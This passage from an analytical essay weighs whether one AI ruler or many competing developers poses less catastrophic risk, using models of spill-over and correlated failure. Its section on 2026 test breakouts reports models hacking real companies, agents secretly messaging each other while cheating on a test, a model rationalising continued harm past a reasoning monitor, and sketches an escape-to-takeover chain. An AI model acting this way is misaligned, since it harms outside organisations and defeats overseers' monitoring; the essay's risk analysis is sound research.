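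One reader of that post asked why Hanson feared a world government with bad goals when he was so relaxed about superintelligent AI with bad goals. The reader argued that superintelligent systems would probably govern themselves very effectively, so they should be just as dangerous unless something made them less prone to cultural drift. Hanson replied that he separates the risks posed by all of humanity's descendants from those that are unique to AI or especially large with it. He sees many general risks but few that are special to AI.

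So Hanson accepts that an AI ruler could fail in this way and denies only that AI makes the problem much worse. His reply does not address the reader's question about drift. Human rulers die, and their successors think differently. If the lock-in argument is right, an AI ruler would be less likely to drift into a fatal goal, but also much less likely to give up one it started with.

There is a good case that a ruler with AI advisers would make fewer disastrous mistakes than past dictators. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why dictators get bad advice. In the model, a leader falls only if she is vulnerable and chooses a risky policy. She could always choose a safe policy, but it has drawbacks, and she cannot tell whether she is vulnerable without an adviser. A very able adviser would know, but if he sympathised with the opposition,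 he could tell her she was safe and let her fall. A less able adviser can never be confident that the opposition will win, so he stays loyal.

A leader who has repressed her opponents expects no mercy if she loses power. She therefore puts more weight on loyalty when choosing advisers, appoints worse ones and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin suggest this helps explain Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which led to the junta's fall.

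An AI adviser that was both expert and certain to be loyal would end this conflict between competence and loyalty. A world ruler would also have no foreign enemies to provoke and no heirs to fight over the succession. Japan's history suggests that a government without close competitors can restrain a dangerous technology for a long time without ruining itself. While the country was largely isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed guns, and their regime lasted more than 250 years. They rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. However, none of Japan's technologies could have destroyed the whole country.

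Some people would accept the dangers of central rule because the alternative is dangerous too. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) answered warnings about the risks of government by saying that anarchy also has risks.

But perfect loyalty may be hard to verify. A ruler who worried that his best AI was secretly loyal to someone else would have the same problem as the dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model. He might prefer a weaker system he could check, and get worse advice. And if his aims were the problem, good advice would only make him better at achieving them.

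A majority vote among a million copies of one overseer could correct random errors, but not a mistake that every copy shares. If the scientists behind the Castle Bravo test had run their calculation on a million computers, they would have got the same wrong answer every time, but a separate government with its own scientists might have noticed the mistake.

How safe a single ruler would need to be depends on the alternative. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent spill-over share, he would be safer than ten independent actors if his own risk was below 0.6 per cent per decade. To have even odds of lasting a million years, though, he would need to keep that risk below about 1 in 144,000 per decade. No government has existed long enough to show that it can keep its risk that low.

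Two experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train models to be loyal to one person and test whether the models still warned that person when a favourite plan would fail. They could also run many copies of a system for months, give them different experiences, and measure how much their aims changed and how often they made the same mistakes. If the copies usually made the same mistakes, restarting them and taking votes among them would offer little protection.

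Egorov and Sonin cite research on leaders who died unexpectedly, which found that individual leaders do the most damage in unconstrained autocracies. That counts against a single ruler, but it does not show whether bad advice or bad aims caused the damage. Historians could investigate this by comparing autocrats who kept able advisers with those who replaced them. If the well-advised ones caused far fewer disasters, loyal and expert AI might make a ruler much safer, but if they caused just as many, better advice would not be enough. However, historians could study only governments that had an outside world to learn from or fear.

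## How one AI actor's failure could reach everyone else

Even with several independent developers and states, one can ruin itself without ending civilisation only if the damage stays contained. Nobody can directly measure the share of such failures that would spread to everyone (the spill-over share), because no AI developer has yet destroyed itself. But the damage could spread in a few fairly clear ways. A system could attack outsiders, or help someone make a weapon that spreads. A provider could collapse when too many institutions depend on it. Rivals could also start a war to stop one actor from gaining a decisive lead.

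### Models that broke out of their tests

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the developer gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developer switches off some of the safeguards used in its public products to find out the most the model can do.

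The trouble at Anthropic, Google and Meta began with tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. A configuration error had left some of the practice machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude mostly treated the real companies it came across as part of the exercise.

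OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models, which had no open internet connection, exploited flaws in the company's systems to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a test. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) covers the Google case. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* covers Meta's.

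| Developer and model | What the model did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter its database |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic, an unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
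| Anthropic, an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task |
| Google, Gemini | Entered protected systems at three companies, then stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Exploited a security flaw at one company |
| OpenAI, mainly an unreleased research model | Ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data |

As far as the developers have disclosed, these attacks injured nobody and ruined no organisation. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. It also found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to hide what it was doing.

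OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they left messages for one another in a shared storage system, divided up the work and passed on what they had found. The first message dates from 12 May. Some staff noticed the messages later that month, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic was slower still, as its earliest incident happened in January and it did not find the transcript until August. The security executive Katie Moussouris, quoted in Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), was surprised that the companies had not been watching their models in real time.

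In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 attack from various points and altered the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

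In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Properly isolated test machines would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

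### From a break-in to a catastrophe

These cases show that a failure inside one company can reach others within days, before the company where it began knows about it. They are much weaker evidence that such a failure could become a catastrophe, because a system would have to do several harder things after breaking out.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) sketch how this might happen. An AI system copies itself to data centres around the world and steals money to pay for more computers, as North Korea's hackers have stolen billions for their government. It then takes over humanoid robots and uses them to make and release biological weapons. The first part is easier to imagine than the rest, but in the 2026 incidents no Claude model copied itself out of its test, and Mythos 5 could not raise the money for a phone number. Robots that can do laboratory work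 unaided are also still scarce.

To destroy everyone, an escaped system would need to survive its developer's attempts to shut it down, acquire enough computers and money, gain the physical means to kill or control people, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. If it had a 20 per cent chance at each step, it would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, and with 90 per cent, about 66 per cent of the time. A system that is good at one step will probably be good at the others, so the danger could rise steeply as models improve.

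Finally, how far one actor's failure spreads depends on how well others can defend against it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected that many AI systems would work together to stop the occasional bad one. This is a good reason to want several developers with comparable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful, because power grids and waterworks often run for years on software with known flaws, and an attacker needs only one flaw.

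One actor's dangerous software can also be stolen and used to attack others. The US National Security Agency had developed a way to break into Windows computers, which unknown people obtained and published. In 2017 hackers working for North Korea built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million. A security researcher stopped most of the spread on the first day, after finding a kill switch in the program's code. If someone stole a powerful AI model, one developer's lapse could likewise become a problem for everyone, and there might be no kill switch to stop it.

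### Weapons that spread by themselves

AI might also help people make weapons whose damage they can't contain. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Sarin can't reproduce, so it harmed only the people exposed to what the cult released. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could help a similar group make a biological weapon, which can multiply after a small release.

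An accident could have the same result. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the outbreak did not spread further because anthrax rarely passes between people. Influenza does so easily, and many virologists think the strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to one from about 1950.

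In early 2025 Bales judged that language models probably did not yet add much to the risk of biological weapons. Around the same time, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that some models without safeguards already outscored experts on virology tests. Models have improved a great deal since, so Bales's judgment is now weaker evidence that the risk is low. Developers can train models to refuse to help make such weapons, and companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of known pathogens. These measures would make an attack harder, but an epidemic usually spreads faster than a vaccine can be developed.

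Even a terrible epidemic might not reach everyone. When influenza arrived in the Pacific in 1918, the New Zealand administrators of Western Samoa let an infected ship dock, and more than a fifth of the population died. The American governor of the neighbouring islands closed them to shipping, and nobody there died of the disease. This is an example of Hanson's protection, since two authorities made different decisions and the better one saved the people it applied to.

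Quarantine works only if the danger eventually passes. Scientists have urged a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might therefore get past the immune system. If such bacteria could also live in soil and water, an island could not close its borders and wait for them to disappear. A weapon made from bacteria like these would have a very high spill-over share, like the worst cases in the vulnerable world hypothesis.

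### When everyone depends on one provider

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but recovery took much longer because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

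AI companies and their customers also depend on shared suppliers. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours, so a customer who paid for both as a precaution could have lost both. A single company also supplied the tests that exposed outsiders to Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark, so its mistake affected three rival developers.

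The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI show how much customers use AI, but not how many could manage without it. A law firm that uses Claude to draft contracts can go back to drafting them itself, but a company that has replaced its programmers with agents may no longer have anyone who understands its software.

Bales notes that AI could make fewer mistakes than the systems it replaces and still cause larger accidents. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run separate systems, each of which fails on one day in 100. On an average day ten hospitals are out of action, and the others can take their patients. If all the hospitals move to one provider that fails on one day in 1,000, each hospital is out of action a tenth as often. But about once every three years all 1,000 are out of action at once, with no other hospital to take their patients.

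Societies recover from outages like CrowdStrike's because most of what they need is still intact. The faulty software does no lasting damage to the machines, staff remember how to work on paper, and people have enough food and fuel until the repairs are done. Rival providers can take over some of the work. If a large AI developer went bankrupt, somebody could buy and run its models, and customers could switch to open models that are only months behind.

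An outage would be much harder to reverse if it lasted longer than the supplies. An attack that destroyed a power grid's large transformers could cause such an outage, since these can take years to replace, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Repairs could also depend on whatever had failed. When Facebook's network went down for about six hours in October 2021, engineers had trouble getting into its buildings because the locks relied on that network. Similarly, if the only experts on a power grid were AI agents in a data centre, a blackout could shut down the agents needed to restore power.

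People also lose skills they stop using. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies and armies to hand one decision after another to AI, since those that refuse will fall behind. Eventually people might be unable to take the work back, and they could lose their livelihoods if they switched the systems off. This would be most dangerous if the provider's AI kept running but pursued the wrong aims, because its customers would know something was wrong but be afraid to turn it off.

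A complete halt could kill very large numbers of people, but many others would probably survive. Farmers in poor countries who depend little on computers would keep growing food. The loss would become total only if something else then killed the survivors or kept them from rebuilding.

### When rivals strike first

A race for AI could also end in war without any system malfunctioning. Suppose a government believes that a rival will soon have AI good enough to disarm it. Waiting might leave it permanently subjugated, while attacking now would start a war that it may survive. A government that considers subjugation three times as bad as the war will prefer to attack once it thinks subjugation is more than one-third likely, assuming an attack would prevent it. The rival can anticipate this and may hurry, hide its work or attack first. As Foresight Institute points out, the danger exists even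 if AI could never provide the power to disarm a rival, as long as governments believe it could.

Governments have faced this choice before. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate, but Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret programme to build a bomb.

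Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such attacks to deter bids for dominance. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. States would warn one another that they will sabotage any project that threatens to put one country in control. They would begin by covertly interfering with a model's training and could go as far as physically attacking data centres. To prevent a wider war, they would explain in advance how they might escalate, keep data centres away from cities and let one another see some of what happens inside. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter AI research done entirely by AI.

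A country's rivals have reason to fear a superintelligent system it builds, whether the system obeys that country or nobody. So Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage either way, and believe that clear rules would make the threats less dangerous.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows that sabotage need not start a war. It spread to computers in other countries but did them little harm because its makers had designed it to target one kind of equipment.

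Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage would be believable between the United States and China. Each has hundreds of AI-related targets, and he argues that neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, which gave neither a reason to strike first. Threatened sabotage requires each side to be ready to strike first, perhaps on poor intelligence.

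The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues also object that a state threatened with an attack on its project may as well carry on, because it loses the project whether it gives in or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the work, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They also argue that the critics are mostly describing dangers of the race itself, which would exist without the deterrence proposal.

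The two sides disagree most about whether anyone could tell when to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise limit, and point out that nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

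The evidence from inside Anthropic supports the critics on this point. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could give only a rough estimate of how much progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less. AI's share of the company's research has also grown month by month, so the change to fully automated research may have no obvious date. A government might wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over a change that hadn't happened.

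Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. But Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection of data centres could signal that a country is preparing to race for dominance, so a measure Mazarr hopes will calm a rival could alarm it instead. His approach is safer if progress is gradual and leads remain short, as they have so far. If one country did start to pull far ahead, promises alone probably wouldn't reassure the others.

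### What survivors could rebuild

A war over AI could become a nuclear war, which Hanson thinks humanity would survive. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine. That would still leave far more people alive than there were in 1800.

Hanson's study of the history of life helps explain why he can accept a recovery that takes 100,000 years. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that life on Earth probably passed through about six extremely unlikely steps, such as photosynthesis and sexual reproduction, before humans appeared. He believes the last of these slow steps is behind us and that complex life has roughly a billion years left here. A recovery of 100,000 years would take a ten-thousandth of that time.

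This shows that survivors would have enough time, but not that they would succeed. They would have to rebuild industry without the most accessible coal and oil, because earlier generations have burned it. They might also fight the same war again. Still, a nuclear war or the collapse of a provider does most of its damage within a few years, and afterwards there need not be anyone trying to kill the survivors.

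A pathogen that persisted in the environment, or a hostile AI system that kept control of weapons and factories, could continue harming survivors. These are the most plausible ways for one AI actor's failure to become a total loss. War and dependence could make them more likely by destroying the laboratories and computers that defenders need or by pushing a frightened government to give an untested system control of its weapons.

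Suppose that one in five self-destructions by AI actors released a hostile system, and that the rest left survivors able to recover. If the system had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four steps after its escape, the spill-over share would be a little over 1 per cent. In the earlier example of ten actors with a 10 per cent common-cause share, the risk of total loss would be about 0.2 per cent per decade, well below the singleton's 1 per cent. If the system had a 90 per cent chance at each step, the spill-over share would be 13 per cent and the risk of total loss would rise to 1.4 per cent. Ten developers could therefore become more dangerous than one because their systems had become more capable, even if no developer had become more careless.

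## Whether competing developers would fail independently

Ten AI companies protect civilisation only if they do not all fail at once. If all ten rely on a training method with the same hidden flaw, ten may be no safer than one. The earlier examples used a common-cause share (the fraction of failures that strike every actor together) of 10 per cent, but nobody has measured the real share. Developers could fail together because they use the same suppliers, train on the same data by the same methods, or learn from one another's models. People everywhere, including the developers' own staff, might also adopt the same bad idea from AI.

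### What developers share

Every developer needs advanced chips, and very few companies can supply them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips used outside China. It earned about 70 per cent of world contract chip-making revenue in mid-2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's designs supplied more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but TSMC manufactures those too. Many developers also rent their computers from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 29, 20 and 13 per cent of world cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

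A war over Taiwan would cut off almost every developer's supply of new chips at once. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a shortage would slow developers down without making any of them ruin themselves. A security flaw in widely used chips would be more dangerous, because attackers could use it to steal or alter several companies' models in the same week. Chinese developers might not be affected, since American export controls have pushed them towards chips from Huawei.

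Developers also build their models in similar ways. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. The models first learn from much the same public text and then from people or other models that grade their answers. If the graders reward answers that merely look honest, every company using this method could end up with a deceptive model. According to the blog essay *Algorithmic Monoculture*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that training systems on the same data reliably made their outcomes more similar, but building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

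Some developers learn directly from their rivals through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By October, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that nobody has published figures on how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on the practice.

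By keeping leads short, copying helps several developers stay competitive, but it may also give them the same weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent nonsense that made models comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on freely available models, including Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. The strings worked against GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in up to 88 per cent of attempts, but against Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2 per cent. The researchers suspected that Vicuna's training explained why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models.

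A hidden motive may be harder to pass on than a weakness of this kind. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. This worked only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, which is not usually true of rival companies' models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

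Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

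Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar ability from other developers. So developers' models may grow more alike as they improve.

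Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of such overlap by asking nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli's equivalent figure for people was between 4 and 6. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the models' figure above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

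The overlap depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 other tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Eight weaker models in the same comparison had an average correlation of 0.90.

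Models' answers also overlap when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 10 and 20 per cent. When asked to advertise iPhone cases, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases.

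Much of that similarity may come from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to one question typically scored about 70 per cent for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, but neither team collected human answers for comparison. The models were repetitive on some topics. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Changing the instructions made the answers more varied, which shows that the models could produce other ideas.

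Pairing models from different companies is one possible way to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reading the internal activity of 15 open models to tell which statements each treated as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted the same false statement 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

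The reason lies in the formula for joint error. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When errors are common, two developers would often fail together even if they were independent, so a modest fall in correlation makes little difference. Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If two developers each have a 1 per cent chance of ruin per decade and are independent, the chance that both fail in the same decade is 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.31 per cent, about 31 times as high, and nearly a third of each developer's failures would coincide with the other's.

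### Why agreement on tests does not measure the chance of failing together

A correlation of 0.3 from these tests cannot be used as the common-cause share, partly because some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the test behind one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, contained mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. As a model improves, these questions make up more of its apparent errors, which could explain some of the rise in agreement among accurate models.

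Comparing models two at a time also cannot show how often they all fail at once. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions. The table shows which models are wrong on each question in two possible worlds.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | A, B and C | A only | B only | C only |
| Second world | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |

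In both worlds, each model gets two questions wrong and any two models are wrong together on exactly one question, so comparing two models gives the same result in either world. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first world and on none in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and counted how often every model in a large group failed. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2 per cent. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen asked such questions without offering choices, all the models were wrong on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

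Models can share most of their errors and still rarely all be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. This last figure is more relevant to Hanson's argument, because the protection he describes needs only one survivor. Everyone could see after a disaster which developer had been right, but the others might outvote it beforehand.

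A model's wrong answer can also ruin a company only if the model acts on it and the company's staff and safeguards miss the mistake. Two companies with the same flaw may also fail at different times. If one hands its laboratory to an AI system a year before the other, and its failure harms nobody else, the second company has a year to find the flaw. A shared flaw becomes a common cause only if it ruins everyone before anyone can learn from the first failure. An attack that works on every model could do this, as could a flaw that appears only at a level of ability that several developers reach within weeks of one another.

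Researchers could get better evidence by testing different companies' models, with their usual safeguards, in the same simulations of dangerous situations and recording how often all the models caused serious harm. These tests would still cover only the dangers the researchers had thought of.

### How developers differ

Developers differ more as organisations than their models do on tests. A foundation controls OpenAI, an independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Chinese developers answer to a different government, so they would not have to obey a US government order that ruined the American companies. An executive who tried to seize power with one company's models would have no authority over another's.

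Developers with similar technology can still train their models differently. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from training on rivals' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance's models should therefore be less likely to inherit Claude's flaws than models distilled from Claude.

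Models can also react differently to the same mistake. In the 2026 break-outs, one supplier's faulty tests affected three developers. Google's Gemini stopped after breaking in, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried on.

These differences protect much better against failures that begin with a human decision than against unnoticed technical flaws. Suppose each kind of failure caused half of all self-destructions, and that 2 per cent of the bad decisions and 40 per cent of the technical flaws would strike every developer at once. The common-cause share would then be 21 per cent. With a 5 per cent spill-over share, ten developers that each had a 1 per cent chance of failing per decade would face a 0.7 per cent risk of total loss per decade, still below the singleton's 1 per cent. If AI systems took over more of the decisions, technical flaws would cause more of the failures, and the common-cause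 share would rise.

### When everyone takes the same advice

Companies and governments may increasingly ask the same few AI models whether a plan is wise. *Algorithmic Monoculture* quotes a Bank of England warning that traders using a small number of AI models could take "increasingly correlated positions". A shared adviser could make a serious mistake, but it can also make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the advisers it replaces.

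Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off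 if neither used it.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 per cent. Their errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
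|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

The first firm to adopt the algorithm gains and its rival loses. The rival then recovers a little by adopting it too, but both firms end up with 6.17, down from 6.21. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. A second, independent assessment might have corrected the mistake.

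The loss in this example is under 1 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) showed that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest get at least half the value they could have got by working together. This guarantee assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source is biased enough to break that assumption, as it would be with a shared blind spot about a dangerous technology, the loss has no fixed limit.

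Hiring data show how far shared advice can align decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied nearly 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used algorithms from one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend or reject them. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If decisions at that rate were independent, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all ten, but 4 per cent were. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, and the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

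Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the models assess 939 applicants, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models despite the shared supplier. An applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Using different companies' models may not restore independence. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Independent choices would have left 0.3 per cent of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview.

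*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, offers a reasonable defence of shared algorithms in hiring. It grants that people whom every firm rejects could object to a shared algorithm, but only if a feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion and not just move it to others. If the number of jobs is fixed, someone always goes without one. This defence does not apply to the survival of AI developers or states, because one actor's survival need not come at another's expense.

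### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

AI could also change which ideas survive. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that human survival has always filtered ideas. People pass ideas on with small changes, and some versions spread better than others. People could not keep passing on a cake recipe that was millions of words long or that killed the cook. The prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing destroyed the society that believed it, and as far as Kulveit knows, nobody believes it today.

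Kulveit compares this filter to a limit on how deadly viruses become. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, so successful viruses tend to leave many of their hosts alive. The limit disappears when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because its survival doesn't depend on the second species. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, they could likewise persist even if they ruined the people who adopted them.

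He gives a harmless early example. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it. AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue, whereas people cooking for one another would have dropped the recipe at once.

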